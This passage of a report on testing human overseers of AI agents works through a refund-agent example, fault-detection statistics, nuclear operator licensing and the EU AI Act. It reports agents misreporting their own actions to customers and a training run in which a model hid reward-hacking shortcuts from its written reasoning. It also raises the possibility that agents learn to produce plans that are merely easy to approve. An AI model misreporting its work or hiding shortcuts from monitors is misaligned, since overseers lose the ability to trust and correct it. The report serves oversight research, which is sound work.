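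Warning reviewers to distrust AI may not help much, because many already do, and they still have to work out which of its changes are faulty. In a survey of 239 code reviewers, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that 16% had high or very high initial trust in changes written by AI, compared with 53% for changes written by people. The survey didn't test whether warier reviewers catch more faults.

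### How experienced developers check agents

Developers who use agents at work take some of the same shortcuts as the participants in these experiments. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers set limits on what the agent could do, planned tasks with it and reviewed the results, but rarely watched it work.

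Many people reviewing an agent's work assumed that it had followed its plan, or that code was correct if it passed the tests. They also skimmed code and summaries for anything that looked wrong. Some trusted the agent more when they were working with unfamiliar tools. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, decided that the lines "looked legit", and released it. Trusting the agent more in these cases is especially risky because people are least able to spot its mistakes.

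Other developers were aware of their limits. One described their understanding of agent-written code as "very surface level", and another approved each line individually because colleagues relied on them to know how the code worked. The interviews don't show how often developers missed faults using any of these approaches. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, for which a quick review may have been reasonable.

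### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that when an agent does most of the work, its overseer gets less practice and becomes less able to judge the results. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Constant requests for approval also tire people, who start to approve without reading. If a company then trains its agent on those approvals, the agent may learn to produce confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve, whether or not they are right. Overseers might then feel more confident even though they understand less.

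The evidence for this argument is incomplete. Much of the evidence on lost skills concerns other uses of AI or comes from people's own accounts, and the effect of training on careless approvals is a hypothesis. The coding experiments above each lasted a single session, so they can't show whether overseers get worse over months. In the silent-defect experiment, people improved between rounds, but they saw their results, which many overseers never do.

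One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise. This difference makes adaptation harder, but not necessarily impossible. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues reply that tired people may not read this material and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. The incomplete comments on assertions increased misplaced confidence in this way. Others argue that better-aligned agents will need less supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet shown this, and that training on poor approvals could make agents harder to supervise.

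Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies, including regular practice without AI and planted errors to test whether overseers are still paying attention. They also suggest tracking whether people spend less time on reviews while approving just as often. That pattern could mean that reviewers have become careless, but it could also mean that the agent's work has become easier to check. Planted errors can help distinguish the two. The researchers acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to evaluate staff instead of supporting them.

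## How would one build a test for the overseers of an AI agent?

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent talks to customers, looks up their orders and makes the payments. An overseer named Nadia reviews the recorded conversations alongside a log of what the agent did, and she can reverse a payment or pause the agent. The agent has five rules:

- Check the customer's identity before discussing an order.
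- Refund only requests made within 30 days of delivery, counting the day after delivery as day 1.
- State the amount and get the customer's agreement before paying.
- Pay no more than £100 in total in one conversation, and pass anything above that to Nadia.
- Pass any customer with a fraud flag to Nadia, without mentioning the flag.

Researchers test agents with similar rules. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces the policy of a retail agent that must identify the customer and get an explicit "yes" before it changes an order. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a refund agent had to send flagged customers to a supervisor without revealing why, but it told one customer about the internal notes on her past refunds.

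### What Nadia needs to know

Goal-directed task analysis, the method used to write SAGAT questions, starts here from Nadia's goal, which is that customers get the refunds they are owed and no others. Interviews with experienced overseers might produce a list like this:

| Decision | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should this refund stand? | Delivery date, amounts paid, customer's agreement | Whether the refund follows the rules | What the agent will do next in this conversation |
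| Should I reverse it? | Whether the payment has left the account | Whether the shop can still recover the money | What happens if I wait |
| Should I pause the agent? | Similar errors today | Whether they have a common cause | How many more customers the error will affect |

The overseer also needs to know facts about the system that apply to every conversation, such as which rules the agent tends to break and what happens when she pauses it.

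### Eight questions and four cases

Six of the questions are about one recorded conversation. On 30 October, a customer asks to return a kettle (£45) and a lamp (£70), both delivered on 2 October. The agent checks the customer's identity, offers a £45 refund for the kettle, and pays it after the customer says yes. It then offers a £70 refund for the lamp. The tester stops the replay here, hides it, and asks Nadia whether each statement is true or false. The last two statements test system knowledge.

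| What it tests | Statement | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The agent has already paid for the kettle. | True | Payment log |
| Perception | The customer has agreed to the lamp refund. | False | The customer hasn't replied yet |
| Comprehension | The rules allow the agent to pay for the lamp without your approval. | False | £45 + £70 = £115 |
| Comprehension | The customer asked for the lamp refund in time. | True | 30 October is day 28 |
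| Projection | If the customer says yes, the agent will probably pay for the lamp. | True | It paid in 18 of 20 reruns |
| Projection | You will still be able to reverse the kettle refund at 7 p.m. | False | Payments leave the account at 6 p.m. |
| System knowledge | The agent makes more mistakes with deadlines than with identity checks. | True | 14 errors in 60 deadline tests, none in 60 identity tests |
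| System knowledge | Pausing the agent cancels payments it has already made. | False | Testers paused a copy, and its payments still went through |

The statement about deadlines reflects a weakness researchers have found in real models. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) ran four AI models through 3,120 conversations in a simulated bank. The models never broke the rule on identity checks, but they mishandled about a third of requests to withdraw from a loan, mostly by miscounting a 14-day limit.

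Nadia also reviews four finished cases, two with a seeded fault and two without. She approves or rejects each one and gives a reason. She does this before answering the questions, because they might remind her to check dates and totals.

| Case | What the agent did | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Late coat | Paid £60 for a coat delivered on 29 September (day 31) | Reject |
| Coat in time | Paid £60 for a coat delivered on 30 September (day 30) | Approve |
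| Headphones, paid | Told the customer the deadline had passed, but paid £80 | Reject |
| Headphones, unpaid | Told the customer the deadline had passed, and paid nothing | Approve |

Each faulty case differs from its sound partner in one respect, so Nadia can't get both right by suspecting every refund near the deadline. In a real test, the customers and goods would also differ, and Nadia would do other work between the two cases. Testers who create a fault by changing a delivery date also have to change it everywhere else it appears, such as in the delivery email, or the mismatch will reveal the fault.

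The headphones conversations read the same, so Nadia can tell them apart only by checking the payment log. In Huyut's simulated bank, the agent broke a rule in 287 conversations, and in 26% of these it told the customer that it hadn't done what it had just done. Some models listed their actions first and noticed the mistake in the date only while writing the message. The percentage is uncertain, partly because the customer's scripted second message assumed that the agent had refused, which may have encouraged the denial.

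Seeded faults should resemble the agent's actual mistakes. *MemComposer* (2026) offers a useful starting list, including false statements, changes made without the customer's confirmation, and telling customers they are being transferred to a person when they aren't. The list also includes claims of actions the agent never took, but an automated check found these in only 0.1% of conversations in the simulated bank. A test full of such claims would reveal little about how well someone supervises those models.

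### A scored result sheet

Nadia gives her confidence in each answer as a percentage from 50 (a guess) to 100 (certain).

| Item | Nadia's answer | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle already paid for | True | Right | 95% |
| Customer agreed to lamp refund | False | Right | 90% |
| Lamp needs no approval | True | Wrong | 90% |
| Lamp request in time | True | Right | 85% |
| Agent will probably pay for lamp | False | Wrong | 80% |
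| Kettle refund reversible at 7 p.m. | False | Right | 70% |
| More mistakes with deadlines | True | Right | 75% |
| Pausing cancels payments | False | Right | 95% |
| Late coat | Approve | Wrong | 85% |
| Coat in time | Approve | Right | 85% |
| Headphones, paid | Reject | Right | 95% |
| Headphones, unpaid | Approve | Right | 95% |

Nadia got 75% of the eight questions right with an average confidence of 85%, a calibration bias of +0.10. She got 75% of the four cases right with an average confidence of 90%, a bias of +0.15.

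Her individual mistakes are more useful than these totals. She probably compared the £70 with the £100 limit and forgot the £45 the agent had already paid. She approved the late coat with the reason "within 30 days", so she considered the deadline but miscounted the days. The shop could train her to count days correctly, but displaying the number of days and the total paid would be simpler. For the headphones, she wrote "the log shows £80 paid", which is good evidence that she checks the log as well as the conversation.

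Twelve answers are far too few to judge Nadia herself. Her nine correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 47% to 91%, so she may not be overconfident. Someone who guessed every answer would get at least six of the eight questions right about 14% of the time.

### Marking answers without a simulator

Testers can mark only some of Nadia's answers against a record, whereas in a flight simulator they could mark them all. The refund agent's log records what the agent did, but no database holds what it should have done. Software testers call this the test oracle problem. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that it is worse for agents, because a final result can look acceptable even if the agent took a wrong step on the way.

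Some researchers avoid the problem by inventing tasks with one correct outcome. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, checks that each conversation leaves the order database in the one correct state and that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. But the database ends up the same whether the agent pays a refund before or after the customer agrees. *MemComposer* therefore has an AI model audit the steps of conversations that passed.

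For the refund test, testers can use recorded conversations and write a short program that applies each rule to the log. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues used programs like this to label agent runs in *Write Once, Check Many* (2026). For rules that depended on several facts, such as whether the user had mentioned the address that the agent emailed, they compared two independently written programs, which agreed on every label. They dropped two rules because the wording was ambiguous.

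Programs check only what someone thought to include, so people need to review the answers too. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a person judged 16 business actions by agents without seeing the automated results. The person and the automated checks agreed on 14. In the other two cases, the checks passed an action that the person rejected, such as a payment made when the request was only for a receipt.

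Reviewers should work from the original policy rather than an AI-written summary. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports an audit of a checklist that an AI model had written from an airline's policy. The checklist allowed some passengers three free bags instead of four and included two requirements that the policy didn't support.

The recording also has to show which policy and which version of the agent were in use. Sample logs in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) include the model version and a digital fingerprint of the policy file, so a reader can check whether it has changed since. If the shop shortens its deadline to 14 days in November, the lamp refund will look late to anyone who marks the October conversation under the new rule.

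In one way, replays are easier to score than control-room simulations, because Nadia can't change a recording by acting on her predictions. But a recording shows only one thing the agent might have done. Testers can rerun the agent from the same point to see what it usually does, as they did 20 times for the lamp question. If it pays in 18 of 20 reruns, its true rate of paying is likely between 70% and 97%, which is high enough to justify "probably". If it pays in only 11, testers should drop the question.

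*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends customer-service tasks for repeated testing because the final database shows clearly whether the agent succeeded. But the results apply only to the version tested. Huyut kept each model the same and changed the software around it, such as how the model looked up the bank's rules. One model handled between 82% and 94% of cases correctly, depending on the software. Testers should therefore rerun the agent and update the answer key whenever the shop changes the model, the software or the policy.

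### Agents that work faster than people can read

The refund agent can look up an order and pay within seconds, and it may handle many customers at once. Richard and colleagues cite studies of people who supervise vehicles remotely. In those studies, the time available to intervene was one of the best predictors of how well supervisors took over, and it often mattered more than experience.

A replay lets the tester control the speed. Suppose Nadia catches 18 of 20 faults with no time limit, but only nine in a similar set when she has 30 seconds per case, as on a busy day. She knows enough to do the job but needs more time. If she catches nine at either speed, more time won't help, and she probably needs training or a better display.

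A replay can't test whether she would stop the agent in time, because nothing she does affects it. To test that, the shop needs a working copy of the agent with invented customers and money. Such a test matters less for overseers who look for patterns over weeks, like the clinical safety officer Gaube and colleagues describe, because they don't have to keep up with the agent.

### When experts disagree

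One expert on the lamp case might think the agent ignored the £100 limit because the customer was impatient, while another might think it applied the limit to each item separately. Neither explanation belongs in the answer key, but testers can often replace a question about why the agent did something with one about what it would do if something changed. They could rerun the conversation 20 times with an impatient customer and 20 times with a patient one. If the agent pays about as often in both sets, impatience probably made little difference. Nadia can then answer a question about the effect of impatience without guessing why the agent paid.

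Some questions still need human judgement, such as whether a message would mislead a customer. Several people should answer each of these independently, and testers should keep the question only if their answers agree. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three experienced data scientists reviewed errors that AI models had flagged in recordings of customer-service and coding agents. They judged each flag as correct, in the right place but badly explained, or wrong. They first practised on examples and discussed their differences. On the 15 recordings that all three reviewed, their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Each customer-service recording took about 20 minutes to review.

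Agreement between labellers depends heavily on the question. Huyut read 100 of the bank conversations without seeing how two AI models had labelled them. Agreement between Huyut and the models was at least 0.81 on whether the agent had denied doing something it had done. It was at most 0.09 on whether the agent had otherwise misrepresented the status of a request, and Huyut dropped that category. Testers should therefore prefer specific questions, such as whether the agent told the customer that it hadn't paid.

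Dropping every disputed question makes the test easier than the job, since some of Nadia's real cases will be disputed too. Testers should report how many questions they dropped and why. The dropped questions can still be useful in training discussions, where nobody needs a score.

### Why the agent's explanation can't be the answer key

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and it is tempting to treat this as a record of why they acted. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, gives a strong reason not to. It describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. (A shortcut here is a way of scoring well without doing the task properly.)

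Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

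If testers had used the written reasoning as an answer key, they would have missed about 11 of every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, before the penalty had taken effect, and 36 at the end. They would have marked down overseers who spotted the unmentioned shortcuts and rewarded those who simply believed the reasoning. The run was not part of any production model, so the figures don't show how often the agents that companies use hide shortcuts.

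Asking another AI model to judge the agent doesn't solve the problem if that model relies on the agent's written reasoning. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised AI judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. The agent's explanation can still help testers think of questions, as long as they take the answers from logs and reruns.

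### How many faults are enough?

Suppose the shop gives Nadia a longer test and she catches eight of 10 seeded faults. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the range of true detection rates compatible with this result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the share of faults Nadia caught (0.8), n is the number of faults (10), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is (0.992 ± 0.314) / 1.384, or about 49% to 94%, so she might miss half of all faults or hardly any. If she caught 80 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 71% to 87%.

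To show with 95% confidence that an overseer catches at least 90% of faults, a test must include at least 29 faults, and the overseer must catch all of them. Someone who catches exactly 90% of faults has a 0.9ⁿ chance of catching all n faults in a test, which is 5.2% for 28 faults and 4.7% for 29. A test that allows misses needs more faults.

| Misses allowed | Faults needed | Chance that someone who catches 95% succeeds |
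|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |

The last column shows why a short test can be unfair. Someone who catches 95% of faults exceeds the 90% standard, but will miss at least one of 29 faults about three-quarters of the time. Failing such a test is therefore not evidence that an overseer catches fewer than 90% of faults.

The test also needs sound cases to measure false alarms. At 20 minutes each, 29 faults and 29 matching sound cases would take more than 19 hours. Nadia may work much faster than Pisupati and colleagues' reviewers, but it still makes sense to spread the faults through her ordinary work. If one case in 50 has a seeded fault and she reviews 100 cases a day, she will see 29 faults in about three weeks.

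These calculations treat each fault as a separate chance to succeed or fail. If Nadia always counts the days wrongly, she will miss every refund on day 31, and a test with 29 versions of that fault would repeat the same question 29 times. Testers should choose a mix of faults that reflects how often the agent makes each kind. Even then, someone who always misses one kind that makes up 2% of the mix has a 56% chance of catching all 29. If that kind of fault could do serious harm, such as paying refunds into a fraudster's account, it needs its own test.

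## What do regulated industries and AI law already require?

In the United States, people who want to operate a nuclear reactor have to pass tests much like Nadia's, with questions that have known answers and simulated events they must respond to. The European Union's AI Act requires competent overseers for some AI systems but doesn't specify how to test their competence.

### Licensing reactor operators

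The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who work a reactor's controls and the senior operators who direct them. Applicants must pass a written exam and an operating test, which includes a walkthrough of tasks around the plant and a session in a simulator (eCFR, *Operators' Licenses*, 1987, with amendments up to July 2026).

The written exam mainly tests system knowledge. It samples from 14 topics, including how safety systems fail, the reasons for the plant's operating limits, and emergency procedures. The questions come partly from reports of past incidents and partly from an analysis of operators' duties, much as SAGAT questions come from an analysis of operators' goals. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, last revised in 2021, sets the pass mark at 80%, with no rounding up. Applicants for a senior licence answer 25 further questions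 and must also get at least 70% of those right.

People who take only the 25 senior questions, for example in a retake, need 20 correct answers to pass. Someone who knows 90% of the material would pass about 97% of the time, and someone who knows 70% would pass about 19%. A short exam therefore separates these two people fairly well, but the weaker one's chance of passing is one reason to require applicants to pass every part of the test, as the NRC does.

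The operating test comes closer to measuring situation awareness. Applicants must recognise alarms, explain what instrument readings mean, and control the plant in normal and emergency conditions. They may consult the procedures and diagrams they would have at work, but must know some things from memory, such as what the plant does automatically and the first steps in an emergency. Researchers disagree about whether to hide the displays during a test, and the NRC's approach offers a middle course by separating what operators must remember from what they can look up.

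In the walkthrough, applicants usually perform or simulate 15 tasks. Some have a time limit, and others require switching to an alternative method. The examiner asks applicants to describe what they are doing and seeing, which helps show whether they understand it. Describing their work may also make them more careful than usual, as the small experiment with photographs of meals suggested.

The simulator test consists of two or three scenarios, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes. Examiners generally don't ask questions during a scenario, so they don't direct applicants' attention to a problem. Applicants work in a crew, but examiners score each person's knowledge separately from the crew's performance. If an applicant starts to make a mistake, it counts against them even if a colleague corrects it. If an applicant notices a colleague's mistake but doesn't correct it, the examiner may conclude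 that the applicant agreed with it. The airline crews who noticed a problem but hesitated to challenge the controller could have lost marks under this rule. That is reasonable in a licensing test, because an operator's job includes speaking up, but it means a low score doesn't always indicate poor understanding.

Under the 2021 revision, an applicant loses three points for one critical error and fails the simulator test for more than one, according to slides from the NRC. Examiners can also recommend failing someone whose mistake had serious safety consequences, even if the points add up to a pass. These rules prevent good performance on routine tasks from cancelling out a dangerous error.

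Examiners have to define in advance what counts as failing a critical task. The NRC gives the example of "if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch, start the pump". An operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would meet this standard, so the standard also needs a lower limit. Tests of AI overseers can have the same flaw. If the standard for Nadia were "pause the agent if it pays refunds that break the rules", she could meet it by pausing the agent after 500 wrong payments.

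The criteria for granting a licence don't include how well applicants think they understand the plant. Applicants sign a form called a "Personal Qualification Statement", but their employer has to certify their training and experience, and they still have to pass the tests. The Commission can waive the tests for someone with extensive recent experience at a similar plant, but the waiver doesn't depend on self-rating either. The Commission can accept an employer's word about that person's past performance and current qualifications.

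These rules show that a regulator can test operators' understanding in detail, but not that the pass marks are set at the right level. Basing the questions on operators' duties helps make the exam relevant. The NRC would need to compare exam scores with later performance to show that people who score 80% run a reactor more safely than people who score 75%.

### Keeping a licence

A reactor operator's licence lasts up to six years and is valid only for the plant named on it. To keep it, operators must complete a training programme at least every 24 months, pass another written exam, and pass an operating test every year. The training covers emergencies that most operators will rarely or never face, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and they can practise these in a simulator.

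Operators also have to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they can work alone again. The requirement addresses the concern Mitchell and colleagues raised about overseers losing skills through lack of practice. But it covers only the number of shifts, not what operators do during them, so the yearly test is still needed to check whether their skills have declined.

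Tests for nuclear plant operators must keep up with changes to the plant. The simulator must respond as the real plant would, and its owner must keep testing it and correcting any differences. If applicants use it for the practice required before applying for a licence, its reactor model must match the most recent load of fuel. Operators must also learn about changes to the plant's design and procedures. A new AI model may differ from its predecessor less predictably than a new load of fuel differs from the old one, so an overseer's test results may go out of date sooner.

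Airline pilots in the United States face regular checks too. Under the standard federal rules, captains must have passed a proficiency check in the past 12 months and had either another check or simulator training in the past six. They also need a yearly check on a normal route. An examiner judges their flying against set requirements, so passing doesn't depend on how confident they feel. Airlines with an approved alternative training programme can follow a different schedule.

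### Testing the control room instead of the operator

The NRC also reviews control room designs. Its review guide, NUREG-0711, describes a final test called integrated system validation, in which experienced crews work through realistic events in a full-scale simulator. Spielman and Hill explain in *A Summary Comparison of Design Evaluation Techniques* (Idaho National Laboratory, 2017) that the test has to show that the control room supports safe operation. Crews should get the information they need, complete their tasks in time with adequate situation awareness and a manageable workload, and be able to notice and recover from errors.

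The same observation can lead to different conclusions in a validation and in a licensing test. If a crew loses track of the water level during a validation, the reviewers look for a fault in the displays, whereas an examiner in a licensing test marks the applicant down for the same mistake. Comparing several crews can help distinguish a design fault from a lack of skill. If five of six trained crews miss the same alarm, the alarm probably needs changing, but if only one misses it, that crew may need more training.

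Researchers may use SART, SAGAT or SACRI, alongside measures of workload and performance, to study a control room's design. Self-ratings such as SART can therefore inform a judgement about a control room, even though they play no part in licensing its operators. Using self-ratings to compare two designs is easier to defend than using them to license people, because the same crew can rate both designs. But crews may not notice what a new display has left out.

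Spielman and Hill assessed common measures against five qualities listed in NUREG-0711: validity, reliability, a suitable scale and frequency of measurement, little disturbance to operators, and reliance on things that are easy to observe. They concluded that the most popular measures of awareness, workload and performance "rarely measure their intended construct directly". They also judged that measures of situation awareness have little validity.

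This criticism doesn't mean that the measures fail. Spielman and Hill treated a measure as less valid if researchers had to infer awareness from something else, but nobody can observe understanding directly. Even the written exam for reactor operators requires an inference. The important question is how well the evidence supports it. Spielman and Hill reviewed a handful of methods and ran no experiment to compare them. They also cited Durso's study of air traffic control instructors as evidence that SART and SAGAT scores both rise with performance, but the study's results were more mixed.

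Spielman and Hill thought eye tracking was promising because it records what operators look at throughout a scenario. But they acknowledged it may capture only perception, the first of Endsley's three levels. They had fewer doubts about simple performance measures, such as speed and accuracy, as long as researchers define in advance when a task starts and ends and what counts as a correct response.

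Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) write in *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* that much of the guidance behind these reviews comes from fields such as aviation and defence and may not apply to nuclear plants. In their experiments, university students used a simplified reactor simulator to check equipment, detect changes and carry out responses. Detecting changes was always the hardest task and produced the highest workload. Measures of workload and performance did not always agree, so a team that finds a new display easy to use may not perform better with it. The students were beginners, but the detection result is a reason for caution in jobs that consist mostly of watching for something to go wrong.

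### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Three articles of the EU's AI Act are relevant to whether overseers understand what they supervise. They apply to providers, which develop AI systems or have them developed and market them under their own name, and to deployers, which use AI systems in their work. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in July 2026.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from | Test or pass mark for overseers |
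|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Support for the AI literacy of staff | February 2025, with new wording since July 2026 | None |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A system that people can oversee effectively | December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers with suitable competence, training, authority and support | December 2027 or August 2028 | None |

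Article 4 covers AI systems of all risk levels, but its requirement is weak. The amended text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires providers and deployers to take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff. It doesn't require them to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual." A company could therefore offer a course without checking what its employees learned. If it did check, it could use a self-rating questionnaire, because the article doesn't specify a test.

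*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort, which somewhat overstates the difference. The original article already depended on effort, since it required companies to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy "to their best extent", and it never defined "sufficient". But a regulator could have asked a company why it thought its staff knew enough, whereas the new wording shifts the focus to what the company did for them.

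The European Union justified the change by arguing that strict obligations wouldn't suit every company and would especially burden smaller ones. This argument is reasonable for a shop whose chatbot answers questions about opening hours, since a formal exam could cost more than the mistakes it prevented. It is less persuasive for a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan, but the new wording applies to both.

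AI literacy is also broader than the knowledge an overseer needs. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the Act's first chapter, defines it as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Nadia could meet this definition without knowing that her refund agent miscounts deadlines.

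Article 14 deals more directly with an overseer's work. Providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard its output, intervene or stop it, and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automation. These requirements cover system knowledge, situation awareness and some of the limits of an overseer's judgement.

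But the provider's duty concerns the system's design, as integrated system validation does. A provider could supply clear displays and good instructions to a deployer whose overseers never read them. Article 26 concerns the overseers themselves, as operator licensing does. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. It doesn't specify how much competence is necessary or how a deployer should check for it.

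Article 14 sets one numerical requirement. Before a deployer acts on a match from a system that identifies people remotely, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must verify the match separately, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. How much this helps depends on whether the two people make the same mistakes. Suppose each accepts 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will accept only 4%. If the same faces fool both of them, they could accept as many as 20%. Even with a second person checking, it is still necessary to find out how well each can tell a true match from a false one.

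Technical standards could fill in some of the missing detail, but the European Union cites delays in preparing them as one reason for amending the Act. Even finished standards may not settle how to test overseers. The Act lets providers use official European standards to show that a high-risk system meets requirements such as Article 14, but this doesn't cover the deployer's duty under Article 26 to choose competent overseers.

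### Which overseers the Act covers

The 2026 amendments didn't change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but they delayed when these articles apply. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the articles apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers. As of December 2026, neither article is binding.

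The amendments also allow exceptions to Article 14 for some of these products if other EU law gives equal or better protection. The European Commission has until August 2027 to specify the exceptions. It can't limit Article 26 in this way, so deployers will still have to assign competent overseers.

Most of the overseers described so far would fall outside Articles 14 and 26 even after those dates. A system that judges whether people should get a loan is generally high-risk, but an agent that handles refunds for an online shop or edits a billing program probably isn't. The shop and the software company would have to support their employees' AI literacy under Article 4, but the Act wouldn't require them to show that Nadia or the code reviewer was competent.

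The Act leaves out much of the work at AI laboratories too. As Eduverse shows, the Act doesn't apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. It normally wouldn't cover an employee who watches for dangerous behaviour while a laboratory tests an unreleased model. The exclusion for development ends once a company puts the system into service, which includes using it in the EU for its own purposes. A laboratory that used its own coding agent at an office in Paris could therefore have to support its reviewers' AI literacy, but it wouldn't have to test whether they could find a fault in code the agent wrote.

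## What should AI laboratories and deployers measure in their oversight staff?

Employers who need competent overseers have little official guidance on how to test them. BSI, Britain's national standards body, has issued two drafts on human oversight for comment, *BS ISO/IEC 42105 Information technology* (2025) and *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, goes further in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist includes planted anomalies, a measured error detection rate and training on a system's limits, but it is a self-assessment tool and sets no number of test items or pass mark.

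This report proposes a five-part standard, which no official body has endorsed. It consists of a test of system knowledge before assignment, probes on replayed runs, seeded faults mixed with sound cases, a confidence rating on every answer, and retesting at fixed intervals and after each major model change.

### What each part requires

Nobody should supervise an AI system alone before passing a test of system knowledge. The questions should cover how the system fails, what is missing from its logs, and how to stop it. Many can come from the system's past errors, much as the NRC's exam for reactor operators draws on past incidents. Boeing 737 MAX pilots lacked this kind of knowledge. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes how an automated function sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly, and pilots with inadequate training struggled to override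 it. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Staff with technical experience should take the test too, because in the university admissions study, people with more of it felt they understood the model better but scored no higher.

For the probes, the overseer watches a recorded run until the tester stops it, then answers three questions: what has happened, what it means and what the agent will probably do next. Testers should score the three kinds of question separately, because air traffic controllers who did well only on questions about the present tended to work less efficiently. The right answer to some questions should be that the log doesn't contain the information, because people who studied explanations of disease-risk models were most overconfident when the explanation lacked the information they needed.

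Seeded faults are the most important part because catching them comes closest to the job. Airport screeners who caught more fictional threats also caught more real items in covert tests. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and disputed 10% of the correct assessments. They often disagreed with an assessment but left their own rating of the video unchanged. Testers should therefore record what an overseer noticed as well as what she did about it.

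The software has to intercept every seeded fault before it takes effect, whatever the overseer decides. Testers also need to try each fault on several experienced people, because equally good overseers may get very different scores if their faults differ in difficulty. The silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted varied widely in difficulty, although their pilot hadn't revealed this.

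*Human review*, from Britain's data protection regulator (the ICO), suggests, as one option, deliberately giving reviewers misleading information when they disagree with the AI. This could show whether an overseer abandons a correct objection under pressure. Because this test deceives staff, employers should tell them beforehand that it may happen.

Overseers give their confidence in every answer and verdict as a percentage. This takes seconds and shows where they are sure but wrong, as programmers usually were when they missed a silent defect. Training should start with these cases.

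The EDPS recommends reviewing oversight whenever a system changes, and overseers should retake the test after any major change, meaning a new underlying model, new tools or permissions, or new rules for the agent. Because suppliers may also change a model without saying so, testers should rerun the agent each month on the cases behind the answer key. If more than one answer in ten is different, they should treat that as a major change. An overseer should also retake the test after three months away from the work or after missing a serious fault in a real case.

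### Three levels of demand

The proposal sets higher standards for overseers when a missed fault could do more harm. Low-stakes review covers work such as checking draft replies to customers, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. High-risk deployment covers decisions about loans, jobs or medical treatment. The strictest level is for laboratory staff who monitor agents or approve the release of new models.

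| Part | Low-stakes review | High-risk deployment | Laboratory monitoring and release approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| System knowledge questions | 20 | 40 | 60, plus stopping an agent in a working copy |
| Probes on replayed runs | Optional | 30, from 10 runs | 60, from 20 runs |
| Seeded faults in 12 months | 30 across the team | 30 per person | 61 per person |
| Sound cases scored in 12 months | 60 across the team | 60 per person | 120 per person |
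| Confidence rating | Every answer | Every answer | Every answer |
| Repeat of questions and probes | Every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
| After a major model change | 10 questions on what changed | 20 questions and probes, then 10 new faults | All questions and probes, then 20 new faults |

The numbers of faults come from the same statistics as Nadia's refund test. Thirty faults give a rough estimate for one person, and 61 can show that she catches at least 90% of faults even if she misses two of the 61. At the lowest level, the pooled results show whether the team's review works but can't be used to judge any individual.

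Some release approvers see only a few models a year, and the file on each may take days to read. They need shorter test items, such as one safety claim with the results meant to support it. In a faulty item, the results might come from an earlier version of the model or leave out a test the model failed.

### Setting a pass mark

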